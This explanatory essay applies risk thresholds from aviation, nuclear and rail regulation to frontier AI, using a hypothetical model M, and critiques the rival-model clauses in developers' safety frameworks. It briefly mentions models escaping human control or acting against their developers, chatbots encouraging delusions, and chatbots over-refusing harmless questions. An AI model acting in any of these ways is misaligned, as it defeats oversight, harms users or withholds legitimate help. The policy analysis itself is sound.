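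A limit for each model also fails to cap the total risk, because nobody knows how many frontier models there will be. If twelve companies each released one model with a yearly risk of exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one led to a catastrophe would be about 1 in 8,300 a year. The officials who worked on Concorde avoided this problem by starting with a limit on the total risk and dividing it up. HSE tried the same for nuclear power in 1988, suggesting a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. By 1992 it had gone back to judging plants one at a time, partly because nobody knew how many reactors companies would propose or how safe they would be.

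Researchers have begun to produce the estimates needed for risk thresholds. SaferAI, a French research organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. Each model breaks an attack into steps and combines estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible values to produce a range of results.

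In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of biological attacks. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers also protected their models and sellers of synthetic DNA screened their orders.

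Taken at face value, these medians imply that AI without the safeguards adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or about 1 in 83, which is 1,200 times a ceiling of 1 in 100,000. Even with the safeguards, AI adds 1 in 1,000 a year, 100 times the ceiling. The forecasts cover all AI models together, so they don't show that any one model exceeds the ceiling. They are also far too coarse to show this, because an expert would have to distinguish a risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.301 per cent to tell whether a model had added 1 in 100,000.

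### Can anyone know that a risk is below 1 in 100,000?

The main objection to numerical limits for AI is that nobody can measure the probabilities. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000. The years would also not be comparable, because the models and the people who attack them keep changing.

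Aviation and nuclear engineers cannot observe such rare events either, so they calculate the risk from events they can observe. For example, they can measure how often each part of an aircraft fails. If two parts each fail on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in 10 billion. But the failures may not be independent. A fire or a bird strike can destroy two systems at once, and the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes.

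A developer can analyse an AI catastrophe in a similar way, by describing how it might happen and estimating each step. Suppose that ten people a year try to misuse M, that an unfiltered M gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that the available filter stops nine attempts in ten. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that each of the three numbers is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, and the developer can be 90 per cent confident that the yearly chance is within a factor of about 6.7 of the estimate, or between 1 in 67,000 and 1 in 1,500. If all three numbers were three times too low, the true chance would be 27 times the estimate, or about 1 in 370.

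This range is wide, and the real one is probably wider. Pumps fail by accident, but an attacker looks for a way around a filter, and one trick may defeat both the filter and the model's own training. Aviation offers little help because the FAA's analysis of outside events excludes sabotage. An estimate also misses any attack that nobody has imagined, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

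Nuclear regulators have long had similar doubts about software. In 1992, HSE thought no one could justifiably claim that a computer program protecting a reactor would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. It wanted such programs to be as simple as possible, with a separate hardwired system as a backup. A language model is far more complicated than any reactor's shutdown program. The equivalent of the hardwired backup would be a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders.

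Regulators also add a margin for what they can't calculate. In 1988, analysts put the chance of a large release of radiation from a modern reactor at about 1 in 1 million a year. HSE allowed for human error and other factors the analysis had left out, and concluded only that the true figure was below 1 in 100,000. ONR still expects operators to offset uncertainty with cautious assumptions. But it prefers realistic estimates when comparing risks with its limits, because those limits came from real accident figures. A regulator that combined a strict limit with pessimistic estimates could demand far more safety than it intended.

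When the uncertainty is too great even for this, HSE uses scenarios instead. If scientists have good reason to suspect that a chemical causes cancer but can't say how often, HSE may assume that it does and require strict controls. A developer could likewise assume that some users will try to build a weapon and will get past the filter, and then check what else would stop them.

When there is doubt about whether a nuclear plant is safe, the burden of proof falls on the operator, which may not run the plant without a licence and an adequate safety case. HSE adds that a lack of evidence of risk is not evidence that there is no risk. If an AI developer had to meet the same condition, it could not ignore the limit on the grounds that nobody can measure the risk. That uncertainty would instead be a reason not to deploy the system. This seems right for a company that wants to expose strangers to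 a possible catastrophe. But no developer can prove that it has thought of everything, so a regulator that insisted on certainty would ban every powerful model, including those that save lives.

Some absolute rules don't depend on probabilities. The FAA, for example, bans aircraft designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. HSE says Britain would not license a reactor like the one at Chernobyl, whose design allows the nuclear reaction to speed up when its cooling water turns to steam. An inspector can check for that feature without knowing how often it would cause an accident. A comparable rule for AI might be that no single trick should be enough to get a system's help with a weapon of mass destruction. Testers could switch off one safeguard at a time and see whether the others hold.

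These methods can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 90,000 from one of 1 in 110,000, but they can often show that a system is far above a limit. A numerical ceiling is therefore useful for AI mainly when a system's risk isn't close to it.

### Model M under a ceiling

Suppose that a regulator borrows ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more and applies it to M.

| Version of M | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Compared with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Result |
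|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times as high | Fails |
| Available filter | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times as high | Fails |
| Better filter | 1 in 100,000 | Equal | Passes, with no margin |

M fails with the available filter even if the developer's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 6.7, since the bottom of the range, 1 in 67,000, is still above the ceiling. Its pass with the better filter is much less certain, because with the same uncertainty the true risk is as likely to be above the ceiling as below it. A regulator that wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below the ceiling would need a best estimate of about 1 in 670,000.

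The ceiling is also high for a disaster of this size. ONR's limit covers accidents that kill as few as 100 people, while M's catastrophe would kill 100,000. If HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 10 million for 100,000 deaths, and no version of M would pass. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit is also 1 in 10 million, so it would give the same result. However, HSE warns that its figure may not suit risks very different from those of an industrial site.

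A limit on individual risk would be useless here. If everyone in the world were equally exposed, an unfiltered M would give each person about a 1 in 80 million chance a year of dying in the catastrophe, far below the 1 in 1 million that British regulators consider broadly acceptable.

Individual limits work better for M's medical advice. Someone who asks M 20 questions a year has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal error, which falls in the middle zone. The developer could therefore offer the advice, but it would have to keep reducing errors until the cost of doing so grossly exceeded the benefit. If *k* were 3, it would have to pay up to $3.90 an answer, rather than $1.30, for a second model that caught a tenth of the serious errors.

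The ceiling would keep M off the market for six months, until the better filter was ready. During that time people would go to human advisers, and 50 more of them would die than if M had been available. Releasing M with the current filter would add 5 expected deaths from catastrophe over the same period. The developer might argue that six months at the higher risk carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, and that M would be within the limit after that.

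ONR accepts in its guidance that temporary risks of this kind are sometimes necessary in nuclear plants, but an operator may not justify one only by its short duration or by averaging it over a longer period. HSE would allow an activity above the ceiling for "exceptional reasons", and saving 50 lives might be one. If a regulator made that exception, the ceiling would no longer be a level of risk that no benefit can justify. If it refused, about 50 patients would die to spare everyone else a 1 in 20,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people.

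## When does a demand for more safety compare AI with an impossible ideal?

A regulator who keeps M off the market for six months can point out that it makes 100,000 serious medical errors a year and might help someone commit mass murder. But patients who can't ask M will ask human advisers, who make twice as many errors, so M's faults alone don't show that people are better off without it. The economist Harold Demsetz criticised this kind of reasoning in 1969, in an article about who should pay for research.

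### Demsetz's three errors

Demsetz described two ways of judging an institution. In the "nirvana approach", an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds a gap and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. In the "comparative institution approach", the analyst compares real arrangements, all of them flawed, with one another. In the passage, which the blog Conversable Economist (2021) reprints, Demsetz also allows an analyst to measure every practical option against the same ideal and choose whichever comes closest. The mistake, which economists now usually call the Nirvana fallacy, is to condemn one option for falling short of the ideal without looking at the others.

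In a 1962 paper, Kenneth Arrow claimed that private companies invest too little in invention, partly because it is risky, and concluded that the government or some other non-profit body should finance it. Demsetz found three errors in Arrow's argument, and Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds the same three in proposals for regulating AI.

One of these errors, which Demsetz called "the grass is always greener", is to assume that an alternative would be better because the current arrangement is flawed. Arrow had shown that the market falls short of an ideal, but Demsetz replied that nobody can tell whether a government would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". Politicians also avoid risks, for example, because they fear losing elections. Zhang thinks people make the same error when they call for human oversight by listing an AI system's mistakes without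 asking whether a human overseer would make fewer. He also argues that supporters of licensing AI models describe the failings of AI companies, but still need to show that regulators, who have less expertise and react more slowly, would control the risks better.

The "free lunch" error is to ignore what must be given up to get an improvement. Arrow had noted that inventors could not buy many of the contracts that would pass their risks to other people. Demsetz replied that such contracts might be missing because they cost more to arrange than they are worth. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his objection that calling the result inefficient would "deny that scarcity is relevant". Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which lists the kinds of content that providers must prevent. He reads it as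 a demand for zero risk, which a company could approach only by making its chatbot refuse many harmless questions.

The remaining error is to assume that "people could be different". Arrow had observed that insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care. Demsetz treated this carelessness as a cost like any other. Mining companies are not considered inefficient for leaving iron ore in the ground when it is too expensive to dig up. Zhang argues that a proposed legal duty for language models to tell the truth makes this mistake, because models learn from what people write and people often write false things. He also objects to rules that would require AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than any human can.

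Zhang's examples are not equally convincing. A chatbot that refuses too much does burden its users, but lawmakers could impose a duty to tell the truth without assuming a world free of careless speech. A court could ask whether a developer had taken reasonable steps to reduce false answers, and weigh those steps against their cost. Zhang's confidence in companies needs the same scrutiny he asks for governments. He argues that competition pushes them to make their models safer, especially when users can see the improvement, but M's users can't see whether M has become less helpful to a murderer. Zhang says he is criticising how people argue for AI rules, not the conclusion of any particular proposal. To show that a rule asks too much, someone would have to estimate the burdens it imposes and what would happen without it.

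### What waiting for better cars would cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made such an estimate for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what matters. Suppose that *D* people would die on the roads in a year without driverless cars, that driverless cars do a share *s* of the driving, and that they cut the death rate per mile by a fraction *g*. The number of lives they save that year is

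*D* × *s* × *g*.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Self-driving cars that were 10 per cent safer and did a tenth of the driving would have saved about 370 of them. If the cars had been 90 per cent safer and done 80 per cent of the driving, they would have saved about 26,600. Saving many lives therefore requires self-driving cars to be both much safer and widely used, and drivers take decades to replace their cars.

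*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the full model, which has more inputs. Users choose how fast driverless cars spread and improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, whether human-driven cars also become safer, and how much more people travel when they don't have to drive. The model estimates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

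| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars do 80% of the driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The strict policy delays nearly perfect cars by only five years, but it delays the first purchases by 20 years, so late adoption probably explains most of these deaths.

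Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. This is to be expected, because a car that is already safer than a human driver saves lives as soon as it is used, and in the model its early use doesn't make later cars worse or less popular, though in reality it might. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" the two policies. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and said that this had no influence on the work.

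AIER, an American free-market institute, uses the same reasoning with much less care. It suggests that if driverless cars would cut annual road deaths from 42,000 to 41,000, then regulators kill a thousand people with every year of delay. That would be true only if driverless cars could replace all others overnight. If they did 1 per cent of the driving in their first year, a year's delay would lead to about ten more deaths. AIER would rather rely on lawsuits and insurance than on approval in advance, but it makes the mistake of assuming they would work better without examining how well they would work.

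The comparison of early and late release also depends on whether cars can improve without being widely deployed. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but judged this implausible. Groves told Medical Xpress (2017) that nearly perfect cars might be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". Waymo's cars have since come close to that standard, after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* cites an earlier Waymo figure, 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over some 220 million driverless miles, and argues that it is now reasonable to require driverless cars to be ten times as safe as people.

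A standard that looked like an impossible ideal in 2017 was close to an existing product nine years later. However, the caution may still have done harm, because Waymo improved its cars on public roads in only a few cities while people elsewhere died in crashes that its cars might have avoided. Its experience shows that a developer has options between selling a barely adequate product everywhere and waiting for a perfect one.

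### Does the argument carry over to advanced AI?

The case for releasing driverless cars early depends on what happens if they turn out to be worse than expected. Each crash kills a few people at most, and the police and insurers soon notice. The company can then take the cars off the road, which limits the number of deaths, and find and correct the fault so that the next version is safer.

M's medical errors mostly fit this description. They harm one patient at a time, and the developer can use them to improve M. They are harder to notice than crashes, because a patient may die months after bad advice without anyone connecting the two. The developer would therefore have to follow up a sample of patients. The errors are less independent than human errors, since all copies of M share blind spots. Even so, a developer that monitored M carefully could discover it was worse than human advisers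 and withdraw it before the harm grew very large.

The risk of catastrophe differs in all these respects. A single event would kill 100,000 people, and the attacker would try to hide the preparations. The developer would also learn almost nothing about that risk from using M without incident, because even a model ten times as dangerous as estimated would almost certainly get through its first six months without a catastrophe. The developer could learn more from failed attempts at misuse, which show how attackers try to get around the filter. But it would see only the attempts it detected, which might not include the successful ones.

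Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast a technology should spread, partly because they make different assumptions about how people discover its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, which makes it best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. Quartz explains that one reason for caution is that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the technology.

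Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers harms that people discover only by using AI. Slow adoption also delays the discovery of these harms, so faster adoption is usually better, especially if people can reverse it. Both conclusions could be right about M, because use would reveal its medical errors much better than its danger to the public, and nobody can reverse 100,000 deaths.

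The practical advice differs less than the theories do. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small experiments that would expose harms while people can still limit the damage. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that works best for a regulator who doesn't know how anyone will learn about a technology's effects and can't rely on developers to report honestly. Their answer resembles a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies experiment freely up to a hard limit.

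### Waiting is a real option

Someone who asks for a delay, a limited release or another safeguard is proposing a real arrangement, so Demsetz's argument gives no reason to dismiss the request. But under that argument, the person does have to say what the extra time or safeguard would achieve and what its drawbacks would be. "Wait until M is safe" doesn't meet this requirement, but "Wait six months for a filter that is ten times as effective" does if the developer has good evidence that the filter is feasible.

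The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of comparison to AI far more capable than people. He rejects the idea that going without it would be risk-free, because about 170,000 people die every day and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if AI ended ageing. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

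(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* could be as high as 97 per cent.

This figure comes almost entirely from the assumed benefit. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most a third. Bostrom also counts only people alive today, and says that extinction would matter much more to someone who included future generations.

Bostrom finds that delaying deployment can be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime, and that the best delay depends on how fast the research goes. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little while more people die. The longest delays make sense when progress is moderate. In many of his examples, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm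 than good.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also finds that the value of a delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. If a laboratory instead spent several months using all its computing power for safety research, then resumed development and finished no more than a year late, the risk would fall to 8 per cent, even if the research were somewhat less productive than Gan assumes. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. But if the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no plan could keep the monthly risk under his ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the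 AI Futures Project, so they are a better guide to how the trade-off works than to the size of the risk.

Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using the current one. During a pause in development, the first danger stops but the second continues. A pause is therefore not a risk-free baseline either, particularly if the developer keeps using its latest model internally.

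Developers can make the opposite mistake to the one Demsetz described, by treating things they could change as fixed. If M's developer says that the public must choose between M with its present filter and no M at all, it leaves out the safeguards it could still build and the ways it could release M to fewer people. A developer may also say that waiting is pointless because a rival will release a similar model anyway. The rival may do so, but its behaviour can depend on what the developer and governments do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer whose follower is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months, a figure that largely reflects the paper's assumption about how quickly followers catch up. The paper also examines agreed pauses of two and three years, in which the follower stops too.

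Irreversible harm is another reason to take waiting seriously. Deaths during the wait are as irreversible as deaths in a catastrophe, but the deaths in a catastrophe all come before anyone can respond. A developer that waits can still release M later, so if human advisers turn out to be worse than expected, it can end the delay at any time and prevent the remaining deaths.

### Should M's developer wait for the better filter?

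M prevents 100 deaths a year in medicine. With the available filter, it also causes 10 expected deaths a year from catastrophe, so it saves 90 lives on balance. With the better filter, it would save 99. If the developer waited six months for the better filter, it would give up 45 lives and then save 9 more a year, so it would take five years to make up the loss.

But the developer can release M now and install the better filter when it is ready.

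| Plan | Net lives saved after 6 months | After 5½ years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and keep the available filter | 45 | 495 | 900 |
| Wait for the better filter | 0 | 495 | 941 |
| Release now and upgrade after 6 months | 45 | 540 | 986 |

Releasing now and upgrading later always saves 45 more lives than waiting. If the filter were late and the wait stretched to two years, 180 lives would be lost, and it would take 20 years to make up the loss.

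The upgrade plan depends on the developer keeping its word and keeping control of M. Once M is earning money, the developer might put off installing a filter that annoys some customers. If someone stole a copy of M during the first six months, they could run it without any filter, and the upgrade would never reach that copy. A regulator could reduce the risk of delay by approving M for only six months and renewing the approval once the better filter was in place.

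The result depends even more on the estimated risk of catastrophe. If the estimates are ten times too low, M with the available filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, or 100 expected deaths, which cancel out the medical benefit. Waiting six months for the better filter would then lose no lives on average, and would avoid a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. If the true risk were higher still, releasing M early would cause more deaths than it prevented. With the better filter, and estimates ten times too low, M would cause 10 expected deaths a year and save 90 lives a year on balance.

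Experts do make errors of this kind. In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute recalls an American thermonuclear test in 1954 whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had built the device themselves, whereas M's developer has to estimate what unknown attackers will do.

The developer can't know in advance how wrong its estimate is, so it has to average the risk over the possible errors, and large underestimates affect that average most. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the true risk is within a factor of 6.7 of its estimate, as in the earlier calculation. The average risk is then about twice the middle estimate, because the high values add more than the low values take away. M would cause about 20 expected deaths a year and still save 80 lives on balance, so early release would remain the better plan. Suppose instead that the estimate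 is probably right but has a 1 in 10 chance of being a hundred times too low. The expected deaths then rise to 109 a year, which is more than M prevents, so the developer should wait.

A limited release would protect the developer against part of this uncertainty. Suppose that for six months the developer offered M only through clinics that check who is using it. M would still handle 60 per cent of the medical questions it would get in a full release, with 90 per cent less risk of misuse.

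| First six months | Net lives saved if the estimate is right | If it is 10 times too low | If it is 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 45 | 0 | −450 |
| Release through clinics | 29.5 | 25 | −20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing M through clinics saves about 15 fewer lives than full release if the estimate is right. If the only other possibility is that the estimate is ten times too low, releasing M through clinics saves more lives on average when the chance of that error is above 38 per cent. If the estimate could instead be a hundred times too low, a chance of about 3.5 per cent is enough.

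## Can a developer justify a risk by pointing to rival models?

The comparison of M's release plans counted every catastrophe that someone might cause with M's help. Some attackers would have succeeded anyway with another company's model, so M's developer could argue that only M's marginal risk matters, meaning the difference M makes to the total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six large AI developers had left room for some form of this argument in their safety frameworks by October 2025. Even if the argument is correct for each company, the total risk can grow until it is unacceptable.

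### Compared with what?

The idea entered AI policy largely through a dispute over open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the danger of an open model depends on what it adds to existing risks. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

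- describe the threat, including who might attack and how
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- list the defences that already exist
- look for evidence of what the open model would add
- judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition
- state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

The steps about defences are easy to forget. If spam filters already catch most fraudulent emails, for example, a model that writes more of them may do little extra harm. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to earlier research on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to tell how much open models add to those risks. That finding doesn't support either side of the dispute, because an unmeasured risk could be small or large.

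Evidence on how a model's risks compare with those of its rivals is still scarce. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, and a comparison made on the day of release may go out of date because users can train an open model further and weaken its safeguards.

Besides comparing a model with human workers, developers use at least four baselines.

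| Baseline | Question for the developer | What can raise the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | What could attackers do with the technology of, say, 2023? | Nothing, because the date is fixed |
| Existing tools | What could they do with a web search? | Better tools, including AI in search engines |
| The developer's previous model | What could they do with the model already on sale? | Each of the developer's own releases |
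| Rivals' models | What could they do with another company's model? | Any dangerous release by a rival |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first of these a "pre-AI" baseline and contrast it with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. The choice can make a very large difference. With a pre-AI baseline, M's developer has to count attackers who would otherwise have used a rival's model, because the baseline excludes that model, but with a post-AI baseline it can leave them out.

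### A rule from the railways

Under a European rule called GAMAB, a new transport system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The name stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". Because the comparison is overall, a new signalling system may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

The railway rule doesn't normally let risk build up, because a new signalling system replaces an old one. If the new system is no more dangerous, passengers are at least as safe as before. But a new AI model usually joins the models already on the market, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no worse than any of the others. The railway rule also uses the state of the art as its baseline, whereas an AI developer that points to a careless rival is using a much lower standard.

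Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory studying a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulation that keeps the existing risk low, and frontier AI developers do not work under such regulation.

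### When ten developers make the same argument

Suppose that rivals' models together carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. M's developer is thinking of releasing M without a filter. The chance that someone would use M to cause such a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000 a year, but nine in ten of the attackers who succeeded with M would have succeeded with a rival's model. If *R* is the absolute risk through M, and *q* is the share of successful attackers who would have succeeded anyway, M's marginal risk is

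*R* × (1 − *q*) = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

Releasing M would therefore raise the total from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The developer might consider that increase acceptable. Nine other developers then make the same calculation about their own models and reach the same conclusion.

| Unfiltered models released | Total yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Increase from the latest release |
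|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 11 in 10,000 | 110 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 in 10,000 | 150 | 7% |
| 10 | 20 in 10,000 | 200 | 5% |

The ten releases double the risk, although no single developer has added more than a tenth to it. Each release looks less harmful than the one before because it adds the same amount to a larger total. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. They point out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

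A rule based on percentages would let the risk grow even faster. If each new model could add 10 per cent to the existing total, ten releases would multiply the risk by 2.6 and fifty would multiply it by about 117. Deepika Raman and her colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They particularly criticize developers that justify each open model by comparing it with their own previous one.

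The example assumes that every new model adds as much risk as the last. The tenth model might add less, because attackers would already have plenty of others to choose from, or it might add more, if attackers could combine it with the others. Assessing one release at a time would miss either effect. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

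### When does one more dangerous model make no difference?

The marginal-risk argument depends on *q*, the share of successful attackers who would have succeeded anyway. If M's developer believes that *q* is 90 per cent but it is really 50 per cent, M adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, not the 1 in 10,000 the developer estimated. Williams and colleagues describe three conditions that must hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse.

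Attackers would have to know about the rival's model. Many might not, especially if its dangerous abilities were not public, and they might try a famous model first. They would also have to be able to switch easily, which is usually simple between two online chatbots but harder if the rival's model is open and needs expensive hardware. Finally, the two models would have to be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because an attacker could use one model for the steps that the other does badly.

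The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot encourages delusions, a second chatbot that does the same will reach people who never used the first. Similarly, if each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent, and two escaped models might help each other.

A developer also has to find out what a rival's model can do and how well the model's safeguards work. Developers struggle to answer these questions even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without being sure that the model had reached the threshold for them. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities and keep its safeguards secret. A company that wants to save money on safety has a reason to believe the exaggeration and assume that the safeguards are weak. Companies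 can reduce this uncertainty by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

Since April 2025, a section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

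The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It works well between two companies that both follow it, because neither may weaken its safeguards to match the other's. It does less to restrain a company whose rival has no safeguards, since even a poor filter is better than none. The restraint on that company then depends almost entirely on how OpenAI interprets a "meaningful" increase in risk, which the framework does not quantify.

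These terms may change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the Astra model as having critical cybersecurity abilities, and linked to the April 2025 update.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of 17 April, lets the company consider rivals' models, among other factors, when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. According to the framework, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also accept weaker protection against theft than it normally recommends if that protection at least matches what similar models have. The passage contains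 no equivalent of OpenAI's duties to confirm the facts, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the previous version down partly because that version let Google DeepMind justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

Google DeepMind does not list other models among its considerations when it judges safeguards for deploying a model that could automate AI research. This omission makes sense if such a model might act against its developers' wishes, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger.

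Meta's framework of February 2025 went further than either of these. A model reached the framework's critical threshold only if a specified disaster would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released models that were each enough for an attack, neither model would reach the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other. Yet the attack would be impossible if neither model had been released.

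### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened that exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

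On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends much stronger security for the most capable models, but does not promise to provide it alone.

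Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

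The company also had practical reasons. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case that others should act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

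In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The total risk may be highest when a close competitor is careless, but in that case Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay and says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

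The policy places some checks on this reasoning. Suppose Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Its regular risk report must then explain

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

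The company must also admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly. But Anthropic's own experts write the assessment, and the policy sets no level of total risk at which the company would have to stop.

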